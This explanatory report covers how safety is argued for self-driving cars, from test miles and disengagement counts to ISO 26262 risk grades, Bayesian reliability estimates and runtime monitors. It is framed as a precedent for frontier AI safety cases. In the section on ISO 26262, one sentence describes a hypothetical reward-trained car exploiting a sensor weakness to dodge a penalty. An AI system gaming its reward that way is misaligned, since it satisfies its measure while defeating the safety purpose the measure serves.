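# From Test Miles to Safety Cases: Automated Driving as a Precedent for Frontier AI Safety

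## What has to be shown before a car may drive itself?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task under stated conditions, without a human watching the road. Google began testing self-driving cars on California roads in 2009, and companies now run taxi services in several cities with nobody in the driver's seat. Car makers have long had to show that brakes and steering work, but the maker of an ADS must also show that the system drives well enough. For years, engineers, companies and regulators disagreed about what evidence would show this.

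Developers of self-driving cars at first cited the miles their test cars had driven as evidence of safety. The field has since moved towards the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Self-driving cars are a natural precedent for developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), who also have to vouch for software whose behaviour nobody can fully specify in advance. Several of these developers have published a frontier safety framework, a policy that links a model's dangerous capabilities to the safeguards the developer promises.

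### Taking the driver away

The usual vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), published by ISO, the international standards body, and SAE International, a society of vehicle engineers. It defines six levels. At Level 0 a person does all the driving. At Levels 1 and 2 software controls steering, speed or both, but the person is still the driver and has to watch the road. The term automated driving system (ADS) covers only Levels 3 to 5. A Level 3 car drives itself, with a person ready to take over on request. A Level 4 car doesn't need that person, because it can bring itself to a safe stop if something goes wrong. Level 5 is the same, but with no limit on where or when the car can drive. The levels describe the role that the design gives the human, not what the human actually does, so somebody who ignores the road while using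 adaptive cruise control is still the driver.

Below Level 5, every ADS has an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions (roads, speeds, weather, times of day) its makers designed it for. A robotaxi's ODD might be the streets of one city in any weather less severe than snow. Older safety engineering also limited its claims to stated conditions, but it could rely on a person's judgement to stay within them, as when a pilot is supposed to avoid extreme weather. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that without a human operator, the system itself has to stay within the limits. It should refuse a trip that would leave the ODD, and it also needs a tolerable response when a sudden change in conditions puts it outside.

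Staying within limits is only one of the jobs that drivers did without anybody writing it down. They also noticed and corrected a machine's errors, and dealt with the aftermath when they corrected one too late. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and Widen, a law professor in Miami, collected cases in which robotaxis had nobody to do this. In San Francisco, emergency services reported at least 55 incidents in which robotaxis got in their way, and the fire department's count later reached 74. Often the car had stopped because it could not handle the situation, which lowers the risk of a crash but can block a fire engine. Nobody definitively traced an injury to these delays.

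In a worse case in October 2023, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi braked hard, hit her, and stopped. Its software then lost track of her and steered the car to the side of the road, dragging her underneath. Pulling over after a collision is normally sensible, but a human driver would ordinarily have wanted to find the injured person first.

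### Hazards, risk and ISO 26262

Car makers already had a thorough method for one part of the problem, functional safety, which is protection against harm caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. The functional safety standard for road vehicles is ISO 26262, which engineers have used since 2011, according to *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues, 2020). In the standard, harm is physical injury to people, a hazard is a potential source of harm caused by a malfunction, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

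Development follows a V. Engineers work down the left arm from a concept of the whole product to requirements for the system and then for individual pieces of hardware and software. They build the pieces at the bottom, then work up the right arm, testing single components first and the complete vehicle last. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) describes how each kind of test corresponds to a design or requirement document on the left arm. Each test therefore checks something that was written down beforehand.

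How much rigour a component needs depends on its Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), a grade from A to D, with D the most demanding. One example is unintended braking, which Becker, Arthur and Brewer (2018) analysed for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System*. The hazard is that the car slows more, or faster, than the driver or another vehicle system has commanded. This could happen if the brake controller raises the pressure at all four wheels when the driver is not braking and no other system has requested it.

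The analysts wrote out 201 driving situations, varying speed, road surface, traffic and so on, and gave each hazard three ratings in the situations where it could matter:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal ones).
- Exposure, from E0 to E4, is how likely a car is to be in that situation at all.
- Controllability, from C0 to C3, is how well the people involved could still avoid the harm, with C3 meaning that they mostly could not.

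A lookup table in the standard turns the three ratings into a grade. If all three are at least 1, the grade depends only on their sum. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A, while anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. A severe hazard can get a modest grade in a rare situation. For example, losing directional stability during a hard-braking swerve at motorway speed scored S3, E2 and C3, which gives a B. The hazard as a whole gets the highest grade it receives in any situation.

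The analysts rated unintended braking D. Only one combination of scores adds up to the required 10, so they must have judged that in at least one common situation people could die and the driver could do little about it. They set a safety goal to "prevent unintended vehicle deceleration under all vehicle operating conditions". They then traced possible causes, such as a short circuit, a firmware crash or a fault in the logic that arbitrates between competing brake commands, and derived requirements for detecting each cause or containing its effects. The study produced eight safety goals and 198 functional safety requirements for this one ordinary braking system. Becker and colleagues say that some risk remains, at a level the industry's standards treat as acceptable.

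The ratings are less objective than they look. Two analysts disagreed about controllability when a car accelerates unintentionally on a busy motorway. One chose C2 and the other C3, and a one-step difference in controllability changes the grade by a letter. More important for automated driving, the ratings depend on what the driver can do. The study assumed a driver who was neither impaired nor distracted. It rated unintended sideways motion only B as a brake-system hazard, partly because it assumed the driver would still have working steering.

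The risk calculation depends on a driver, and in 2016 Koopman and Wagner asked other engineers what to do without one: "What 'controllability' do you assign for full autonomy?" Ten years later, *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposed an answer. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, several of whom work at the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, argue that the controllability rating cannot apply directly at Levels 4 and 5. They suggest partly replacing the driver's reaction with the vehicle's measured ability to switch to a backup and reach a safe state in time.

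A cautious engineer could enter C3 everywhere. A hazard rated S3 and E4 that an attentive driver could easily control would then rise from B to D. This would add a great deal of work, all of it aimed at malfunctions. It would not help with a car that drives badly without any malfunction, nor would it settle how to apply the V-model to software that engineers train on examples instead of writing to a specification.

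### Two tests of "safe enough"

ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. A risk is unreasonable if it is "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts", which requires a judgement and sets no numerical limit. In practice, according to Koopman and Widen, engineers list the hazards, reduce the risk from each one until it is reasonable, and then call the system safe.

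Under the other common test, which the industry calls positive risk balance, an automated car is safe enough if it causes fewer harms in total than human drivers would over the same driving. Koopman and Widen identify this as the main criterion in the public safety messages of Waymo and Cruise, two American robotaxi companies. The test is appealing because human drivers kill a lot of people, and a machine that kills fewer seems worth having even if it is far from perfect.

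A system can have a positive risk balance and still pose an unreasonable risk. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that human drivers in a city seriously injure 100 people over a certain number of miles, and that a robotaxi fleet injures 60 over the same miles. The fleet has a positive risk balance. But suppose 10 of those 60 are children getting off school buses, because the software often misses the bus's stop signal, and human drivers would have injured only 2 such children. The fleet then has a repeatable defect that injures these children at five times the human rate. Most people would call that risk unreasonable, particularly if a software change could remove it.

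American recall practice supports their position. NHTSA looks for a pattern of losses that it can connect to a behaviour or a design defect, and it has not historically asked whether the vehicle does less harm overall. One recall concerned a driving automation system whose programming let it roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour.

A defender of the net count can reply that taking the fleet off the road would mean 40 more injuries. This is a serious objection to grounding the fleet, but a much weaker one to demanding a repair. The net count also leaves out who bears the risk. Koopman and Widen note that 11 of the fire department's 74 incidents happened in or near the Tenderloin, a small and poor district of San Francisco. The district also has some of the most frequent emergency calls in the country, which weakens this evidence, but a lower total can still go together with a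 higher risk for some groups.

Conversely, a car could have hundreds of rare failings, each tolerable by itself, that together injure more people than human drivers do. ISO 26262 does not explicitly require developers to add up the risks of unrelated hazards. UL 4600, the 2020 American standard for judging safety cases, partly addresses this by strongly recommending that risks be added up for the whole vehicle. It also lets developers define what "safe" means for their product, so they can rely on either test or both, but they must state and defend their choice.

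Regulators have combined the tests in different ways. The original text of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) merged them by defining a risk as unreasonable if the overall level of risk was higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Under that definition alone, the fleet in the example would pass. The rules that a UN vehicle forum approved in June 2026 keep both tests. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must demonstrate that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and its driving must match or exceed that of a competent human driver.

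The word "competent" matters there because the average over all drivers includes the drunk and the half asleep, so a car could beat that average while driving worse than a sober, attentive person. But nobody has injury rates for competent drivers alone. Draft guidance on the UN rules, as summarised by the regulatory tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, would have manufacturers explain how they apply the idea of a "competent and careful human driver". It would not presume any one approach to be better than another, so manufacturers would choose much of the standard themselves.

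These rules are very new. Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, the version for countries in its 1958 vehicle agreement will be adopted only if no more than one-fifth of them object within six months. On the same day, China published a mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as applying to new vehicle types from July 2027. California acted a little earlier, and it combines the older evidence of test miles with the newer safety case. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a commercial permit for light vehicles requires a safety case and 50,000 test miles with a safety driver, then another 50,000 without one.

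| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2009 | Google begins testing self-driving cars on public roads in California. |
| 2011 | ISO publishes ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. |
| April 2016 | The research institute RAND publishes a calculation of how many test miles it would take to prove a car safe. |
| August 2017 | Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, proposes mathematical rules for safe driving, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. |
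| March 2018 | An Uber test car with a safety driver aboard kills a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. |
| April 2020 | The standards organisation UL releases UL 4600. |
| 2022 | ISO publishes ISO 21448, on cars that cause harm although nothing in them has broken. |
| October 2023 | A Cruise robotaxi drags a pedestrian in San Francisco. |
| 28 April 2026 | California adopts rules that require a safety case. |
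| 24 June 2026 | A UN forum approves the first global regulations for automated driving systems. |
| 30 July 2026 | China publishes its mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. |

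## What can test miles and disengagement counts prove?

When Google first told the public about its self-driving cars in October 2010, it said they had driven 140,000 miles on California roads (*Google is testing self-driving cars*, Los Angeles Times, 2010). By August 2012 the total had passed 300,000, and Google wrote in *The self-driving car logs more miles on new wheels* that there had not been "a single accident under computer control". In October 2013 the project's leader, Chris Urmson, went further and told a robotics conference that data from the test miles showed the cars drove more safely and smoothly than a human (*Data shows self-driving Google cars safer than its human-operated counterpart*, PBS NewsHour, 2013).

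Test-mile totals reflected the combined performance of a car and a trained safety driver, not the car alone. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted in *Driving at Perfection* (2012) that Google's cars had reportedly driven some 200,000 miles with "occasional" help from the safety driver, and only 1,000 miles with no help.

### Counting the takeovers

To show how much test cars relied on their safety drivers, California required every company testing on its public roads to file a yearly report of disengagements, events in which the system or the test driver switches automated driving off. *Google releases detailed intervention rates* quotes the main figures from Google's first report, which covered about 420,000 miles in 2014 and 2015. The software detected a possible fault and handed over control 272 times, and test drivers took over for safety reasons another 69 times. Google judged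 that 13 of those 69 takeovers had probably prevented a collision. Eight of the 13 happened in the first 53,000 miles and five in the next 370,000, which Google found encouraging.

Journalists and analysts soon reduced the reports to one number, miles per disengagement, and ranked companies by it. Google's project, by then called Waymo, went from about 5,600 miles per disengagement in 2017 to 11,017 in 2018. The 2019 figures below for Waymo, Cruise and Aurora are converted from the rates in *California dmv self driving car disengagement report data*. The source for Zoox is *California Releases Autonomous Mileage Reports Car Makers Love to Hate* (Claims Journal, 2020).

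| Company | California test miles, 2019 | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 1.45 million | about 13,200 |
| Cruise | 831,040 | about 12,200 |
| Zoox | over 60,000 | about 1,700 |
| Aurora | 13,429 | about 94 |

The 140-fold gap between Waymo and Aurora may reflect differences in what each company counted, and in where and how it tested, as well as in how well its cars drove. Apple's figure rose from one mile per disengagement to 118 in a single year, while the company cut its test mileage sharply. Its software might have improved that much, but a change in counting or testing could have had the same effect, and the figure alone is not enough to tell which happened.

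Companies counted different things. *California Disengagement Reports reveal tidbits* separates safety interventions, which kept the car from crashing or breaking the law, from precautionary ones, made because the driver was worried. Cruise's co-founder Kyle Vogt said its drivers also sometimes took over as a courtesy to other road users, according to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*. Drivers also have fewer reasons to intervene on quiet suburban streets, and Vogt argued that the reports were pushing companies to test and demonstrate their cars in easier places. Companies could also do their hard testing without reporting it, since the reports did not cover test tracks, simulation or driving in other states, as the California DMV explained when it released the 2019 reports.

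The worst incentive is to have test drivers take over less readily. A company whose drivers wait to see what happens will report fewer disengagements than one that tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt, even though its testing is more dangerous. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) also describes how drivers tend to trust the software more as it improves and watch it less closely, so they miss some situations in which they should have stepped in. The count then falls partly because the software is better and partly because drivers are missing problems. Even a downward trend that reflects real improvement does not show that the latest software is safe, because a single bad update can break the trend, and nobody will know until something goes wrong.

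In February 2020 the leading companies criticized the disengagement rate. Waymo tweeted that it "does not provide relevant insights" into its technology, Cruise called the idea that it indicated readiness for commercial use "a myth", and Aurora called it "misguided". Waymo and Cruise had the best figures in the state, so poor results don't explain their criticism. The criticism was right, but both companies also publicized the measure when their figures were good. Waymo (2019) had published a chart of its falling disengagement rate a year earlier and advertised a 50% reduction. A year after the "myth" remark, Cruise announced an average of 28,520 miles per disengagement for 2020, and no disengagements in the last three months, as The Robot Report recounted. The Robot Report suggested that the measure survived because, with no standard way to evaluate a self-driving car, it was the best information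 available.

California dropped disengagement reports in the rules it adopted in April 2026. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because it included precautionary and routine takeovers. Companies must now report only the cases where a test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. Stakeholders had asked for this, partly to avoid the work of reporting harmless events. The narrower count may miss events that a regulator would surely want to know about. If a test driver takes over because the software has misjudged a cyclist's path, but nothing is broken, it isn't obvious that this counts as a malfunction.

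### How many miles would be enough?

Better counting would not have made test miles proof of safety, because deaths are too rare. In 2012, Smith roughly estimated that Google's cars would need to drive 725,000 representative miles without a crash or human intervention to support 99% confidence that they crashed less often than ordinary cars. For fatal crashes alone, they would need 300 million miles.

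The calculation that everyone now cites came in April 2016 from two RAND researchers, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*. Suppose a car has the same small chance F of killing someone in every mile it drives. Its chance of getting through one mile without a death is R = 1 − F, and its chance of getting through n miles is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. A long clean record is evidence against a high F, because a car that bad would probably have killed somebody by now. To claim with confidence C that the car is no worse than some benchmark, the tester has to drive so far that a car exactly at the benchmark would have had only a 1 − C chance of a clean record. Setting Rⁿ equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives:

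n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so F is 0.0000000109. With C at 95%, the top of the fraction is ln(0.05), or about −3, and the bottom is almost exactly −F, so the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

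The formula also works in reverse, which is the quickest way to see what a company's mileage is worth. At 95% confidence, the highest death rate that a clean record leaves open is roughly 3 divided by the miles driven. By the end of 2015 Google's cars had covered about 1.3 million miles without a death. That only limits the rate to about 230 deaths per 100 million miles, over 200 times the human figure. Google's cars were probably nowhere near that dangerous, but the miles alone could not rule it out. Average human drivers would also get through 1.3 million miles without a death almost 99 times out of 100. (The 50,000 driverless test miles that California still requires would, by themselves, leave the limit at about 6,000.)

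A record with no deaths only supports an upper limit on the death rate. Measuring the rate takes far longer, because the precision of the estimate depends on the number of deaths counted. With x deaths, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 1.96/√x of the estimate. For a 20% margin, x has to be (1.96/0.2)², or about 96. At the human rate, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same 100 cars 400 years. A regulator who wanted this precision before approving a car would therefore have to wait until dozens of people had died in testing.

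Kalra and Paddock also worked out what it would take to show that a car is 20% better than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. They repeated all three calculations for injuries and crashes:

| Miles needed to show, with 95% confidence, … | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| that the rate is no higher than the human one, given a clean record | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
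| the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| that the rate is 20% better than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The comparison gets harder as the car's performance approaches a human driver's. Confirming a 5% lower death rate would take 215 billion miles.

These figures are, if anything, too low. They assume that the test roads are representative of the roads where people will use the car, that the car's chance of failure stays constant, and that the human death rate is known and fixed. That rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a car that is safer than today's drivers could be less safe than drivers ten years from now.

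Critics of the 400-year figure have objected more to its fleet of 100 cars than to its mathematics. In a discussion on a system safety mailing list in December 2025, the software researcher Derek Jones called the figure "just silly". He pointed out that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days of the year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. This is correct, but Lorenzo Strigini, who studies software reliability at City St George's, University of London, replied on the same list that by the time 100,000 cars are on the road, somebody has already decided to release them (Strigini 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). He compared the problem to certifying an airliner. Statistics show that most large airliners have turned out to be safe, but the authority has to judge beforehand whether a new type will be, or whether it is one of the rare ones that kill many passengers before anyone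 fixes the design.

### A billion hours

In the same 2016 paper that described the V-model's problems with driverless cars, Koopman and Wagner used a much stricter target than the human death rate. For a hypothetical fleet of a million cars, each driving an hour a day, they allowed no more than about one catastrophic computer failure every 1,000 days. That is one failure per billion hours, comparable to what aviation allows. Confirming that rate by test driving would take at least a billion hours, and several times that for a statistically sound result.

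At 25 miles per hour, a billion hours is 25 billion miles. By the same conversion, human drivers are involved in roughly one death every 3.7 million hours, so this target is about 270 times more demanding than matching them. The comparison is loose because one figure counts deaths and the other counts computer failures, but it explains why Koopman and Wagner's number is so much larger than RAND's 275 million miles. A reader who only wants a car as good as a human driver can give the larger number less weight.

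The argument is much older than self-driving cars. Koopman and Wagner took it from *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli. Suppose flight software is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure must then be about 10 billion hours. Engineers testing one copy would wait over a million years, on average, to see it fail. If they tested 10,000 copies at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

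Butler and Finelli also considered the shortcut of fixing each bug as it appears, plotting how the failure rate falls, and extending the line. People later did the same with disengagements. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input dropped from 0.98 after the first fix to under 0.001 after the sixth. But to reach the aviation target on the same trend, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and the last would take about 340,000 years of running to appear.

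Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explained in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* why progress slows down like this. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so engineers remove them first. The remaining faults are rare, so each takes a long time to find, and removing it improves the software only slightly. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

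They also gave a simple rule for estimating future reliability from a failure-free record when nothing else is known about the software. After t hours without a failure, the chance of another s hours without one is t/(t + s), which is one half when s equals t. A thousand failure-free hours therefore justify only even odds of a second thousand, and even odds of a billion failure-free hours require a billion hours of testing. Any way to justify the same confidence with less testing would have to rely on other knowledge about the software.

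### What engineers knew before the test

Before a car goes on the road, its makers have run it in simulation and checked its components, and they may have added a simple backup system that stops the car if the main software fails. RAND's formula leaves all of this out. Zhao and colleagues, a group that includes Strigini, worked out how much credit the makers could reasonably claim for it.

Zhao and colleagues take a Bayesian approach, in which an assessor starts with a probability that the car is safe enough and updates it as the test miles accumulate. Normally this requires a probability for every possible death rate, and few people could defend such a detailed set of beliefs. When the data contain no deaths, a seemingly harmless choice made for mathematical convenience can decide the result. Zhao and colleagues require much less from the assessor, who might say only, "I am 90% confident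 that this car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver", and perhaps add a floor below which no real car's death rate could fall. Many detailed sets of beliefs fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion. If the test produces no deaths, the worst case puts the remaining 10% on a car just slightly worse than a human driver, because that is the unsafe car most likely to get through the test without a death.

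An assessor who is 90% confident that the car is good starts with odds of 9 to 1, and 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1, so the miles driven without a death have to multiply the odds by about 2.1. That takes 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure, because a car with the human death rate would have slightly less than a half chance of driving that far without killing anyone. An assessor who starts out only 10% confident has to multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles, well above RAND's figure.

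Prior evidence can reduce the required test driving by 200 million miles, but only by supplying most of the confidence. The assessor who needs 69 million miles was 90% sure before the car left the test track, and the driving raises that to 95%. The assessor therefore needs good grounds for being 90% sure that a new car is 100 times safer than a human, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that how to justify such strong beliefs "requires investigation". They hope the grounds can come from backup systems that don't use machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. This seems reasonable for detecting a dead sensor and stopping the car, but it is less reassuring in a case like Cruise's in San Francisco, where pulling over was dangerous.

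A strong prior also doesn't reduce the number of miles needed once people have died. Suppose the cars have killed 43 people and the company wants to claim that they are 20% safer than human drivers. The classical calculation requires about 5 billion miles in total, while the conservative Bayesian one, with the same 90% starting confidence, requires 79 billion.

All of this assumes that the car stays the same, but developers keep changing the software. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault might be. Zhao and colleagues calculated how many clean miles an update would need after the old version had driven its 69 million. If the assessor is certain that the update is no worse than the old version, all the old miles still count and the update needs no new ones. If the assessor is 99% certain, the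 update needs 19 million clean miles of its own, and at 80% it needs 170 million.

That last figure is higher than the old version needed when it started with no test miles, because the assessor already had a 90% belief that the old version was far safer than a human driver. The assessor knows only that the update is probably no worse than its predecessor. There remains a 20% chance that the old car was excellent and the new one isn't, and more miles in the old car cannot reduce it. Raising the assessor's confidence that the update is no worse from 80% to 99% would reduce the miles required by about 150 million, so a developer has far more to gain from simulator runs and repeat tests that compare the two versions than from additional driving. The same mathematics applies when a company takes an unchanged car to a new city.

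How much of this holds in practice is uncertain. The calculation assumes that neither the car nor the world around it changes. Strigini accepts that this is normally wrong, but defends the calculation as a check on overconfidence. If a claim fails even when every mile counts in full, it will not do better when some miles have to be discarded.

### Finding faults and counting injuries

Road testing remains the way developers find out what their cars get wrong. After a takeover, engineers can reconstruct what the car would have done if the driver had not taken over, as Google did to identify its 13 probable collisions. This work doesn't require statistical confidence. If a car fails to notice one cyclist at dusk, the engineers have a problem to fix, whether it happens every thousand miles or every million. Zhao and colleagues, who reject the disengagement rate as a measure of safety, recommend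 studying individual near misses for the same reason.

Once a fleet is in service, it can drive enough miles to measure the more common harms. RAND's figures are 65 million miles for crashes and 161 million for injuries, which a busy taxi company can reach but a test programme can't. Waymo has published comparisons of its crash and injury rates with those of human drivers. But people often don't report minor crashes. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that official figures miss 60% of crashes and 25% of injuries, so a company that records every minor crash in its own cars needs to choose the human figure for comparison carefully. The fleet's average will also usually cover several versions of the software. And a low injury rate is only indirect evidence about deaths, because automated cars may fail in unfamiliar ways and have a different ratio of injuries to deaths from human drivers.

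None of this helps a regulator decide whether to allow the first driverless car. Kalra and Paddock suggested supplementing road testing with simulation, scenario tests and other methods, but expected that even these might not establish whether the cars were safe before release. They therefore recommended pilot schemes in which developers, insurers, government and consumers would share the liability, under rules that regulators would revise as evidence accumulated.

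## Why did learned driving software not fit the existing safety standard?

ISO 26262 lets car makers justify a brake controller by how they develop it, without driving hundreds of millions of miles. At each step, they check the work against a written description of what the component must do. The same approach could have avoided the mileage problem for learned driving software, but only if someone could write such a description for it.

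Nobody can write a complete specification for much of a self-driving car's software. To find pedestrians in camera images, for example, developers use machine learning, usually a neural network, which is a large collection of simple calculations with adjustable numerical settings called weights. They collect images, label the pedestrians, and run a training algorithm that adjusts the weights until the network's answers mostly match the labels. Nobody writes rules for what a pedestrian looks like, so the nearest thing to a specification is the training set, whose examples leave out almost everything the car will encounter.

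### Potholes, cola cans and pedestrians

Engineers at the certification company TÜV SÜD and the parts supplier Bosch noticed the problem soon after ISO published the standard. Their 2012 paper, *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems* (Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues), begins with an example that involves no machine learning. An airbag should open in an accident, but a computer can't observe "an accident", so designers had it detect a strong enough acceleration in a certain direction. In a case that reached Germany's Federal Court of Justice, a pothole produced the same acceleration, and the airbag opened and led to an accident. The software met its specification, but the specification was wrong because such an acceleration doesn't always mean there has been an accident.

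Engineers can study the airbag's rule in advance, and its output is ambiguous only in a narrow band of accelerations. Recognition software is harder because it has no rule to study until training produces one. Even thousands of hours of labelled driving cover a tiny part of what can happen on a road, and nothing specifies the right answer for the rest. Developers choose a general type of model and fit it to the examples. If they choose badly, say by fitting a straight line to points that lie on a wave, the model can match every example closely and still be badly wrong elsewhere.

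This leaves a gap in the V. Tests of the individual pieces can show that the learning algorithm runs correctly and that each untrained neuron (one of the network's simple calculations) behaves as it should, but not that the trained network will brake for the right things. In an example from Spanfelner and colleagues, a radar-based emergency braking system might mistake a cola can or a gully cover for a car because the radar does not measure height.

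Five years later, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), of the University of Waterloo in Canada, put the argument as the question that engineers now tend to remember: "What is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" Their paper, *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, cited psychological evidence that rules can only partly define human categories like "pedestrian", and that people also need examples. If that is right, more work on the requirements document won't make the specification complete, and machine learning may be the only way to build pedestrian recognition.

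Spanfelner and colleagues proposed treating recognition errors roughly as the standard treats random hardware failures. Engineers would estimate how often an error would violate a safety goal, for example by working out how often a can lies at the angle and distance that fools the radar, and compare the result with an accepted rate. This brings back the problem of counting rare events, though it is easier than proving a whole car safe by driving because engineers can replay recorded data and combine separate estimates. However, they can only make these estimates for situations they have thought of.

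### Five challenges and a monitor

In the 2016 paper that contained the billion-hour calculation, Koopman and Wagner listed learning from examples as one of five ways driverless cars fit the V-model poorly. The other four would remain even if someone could write a specification for what counts as a pedestrian.

One reason is that there is no longer a driver to correct the machine's mistakes. Another is that the requirements are too complex to write down in full. A human driver copes with hail, a deer, or a police officer waving traffic through a red light, sometimes in combination. No document can list every combination, so Koopman and Wagner suggested starting in a narrow range of conditions and widening it in stages.

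Some of the algorithms are also non-deterministic, so the same test can end differently on two runs. A path planner, for instance, may try random routes and keep the best one it finds. The software could therefore pass by luck, and engineers will struggle to confirm that they have fixed a rare fault. Learning makes the results even harder to interpret, because people can't read a network's weights as they would read a program. The network may have learned some accidental feature of the training images, and it will still pass tests whose images contain the same feature.

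The fifth challenge is that the car has to keep operating after a fault. Ordinary driver assistance can switch itself off and hand control back to the driver, but a driverless car on a motorway needs enough hardware and software still working to reach a safe stop.

Their main remedy was to avoid certifying the difficult software. A complex function, which may use machine learning, drives the car, while a much simpler program called a monitor checks its planned actions and shuts it down if the result would be unsafe. Engineers write the monitor by conventional methods to a high ASIL. The complex function can then have a low ASIL, provided the monitor catches its dangerous mistakes. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop, ignoring any delay, so a monitor could reject any plan that leaves a stationary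 object less than 40 metres ahead in the car's path. This check takes only a few lines of code, so an assessor can check every line.

The design works best when engineers can replace a requirement they can't specify with a stricter one they can specify. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) gives the example of replacing "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters" with "detect obstacles within 10 meters". Radar, lidar (which measures distance with lasers) and conventional signal processing can meet the second requirement. Every pedestrian is an obstacle, so a car that avoids all obstacles also avoids pedestrians.

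But sometimes the car needs to know what the obstacle is. Salay and Czarnecki mention the case where it can't avoid hitting one of two things. They also describe a much more common case, in which the car should plan more cautiously around pedestrians because they move less predictably than objects that simply obey physics. Somebody waiting at the kerb is not in the way until she steps out. A monitor that takes no account of her is too lax, but if it treated every object at the kerb as about to enter the road, the car could hardly move.

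The monitor also needs to detect objects independently of the driving network. If it relies on that network's list of objects and the network has missed a pedestrian, the monitor will approve a path that hits her. The car also needs a backup to take over when the monitor rejects a plan. Koopman and Wagner wanted this backup to have an easier and much shorter job, such as stopping the car at the roadside. The Cruise crash showed that even this can take judgement.

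### How much of the standard still applies?

Salay and colleagues reviewed the ten parts of ISO 26262 and found five areas that machine learning affects: hazard identification, fault analysis, the use of training sets, the share of the system that is learned, and the software techniques the standard calls for.

Some of these problems are more serious than others. The standard defines hazards only in terms of malfunctions, so it leaves out the danger of a driver trusting a steering assistant so much that he stops watching the road. The standard is better suited to some of the stranger failures of learned software. For example, a car trained with rewards and penalties might exploit a weakness in its own sensors to avoid the penalty for driving too close to others. Salay and colleagues point out that engineers can trace this to a fault in the reward, a kind of fault the standard already covers.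 Faults in a training set are new, but they cause an ordinary kind of failure, a wrong output for some input, which the existing failure analysis can handle.

The standard's software techniques fit learned components less well. Of the 75 it lists, 34 apply to single components and the rest to the architecture that connects them. About 40% of the 34 make no sense for a learned component. One forbids using the same variable name for more than one purpose, and a neural network has no variable names in that sense. Others need adapting, such as having colleagues walk through the code line by line. Some work unchanged, including testing at the extremes of the input range and deliberately damaging the system to see how it responds, which for a network can mean cutting connections or changing weights at random. But among the techniques the standard recommends most strongly, those that carry over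 are mostly for the lower ASILs, where the risk is lower.

The 40% figure is crude because it gives the rule about variable names the same weight as a check against the specification. In their longer 2018 report, Salay and Czarnecki weighted each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. They then asked how many methods would still be usable if engineers had no specification, or had one but could not interpret the implementation. They did this separately for testing (running the software) and verification (which includes reviews and analysis).

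| Situation | Verification methods that still apply | Testing methods that still apply |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the implementation | 26% | 97% |

A neural network that recognises pedestrians has neither a full specification nor an implementation that people can readily interpret. Each problem rules out some of the standard's methods, and the share that still applies is limited by whichever problem rules out more. At most about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods remain.

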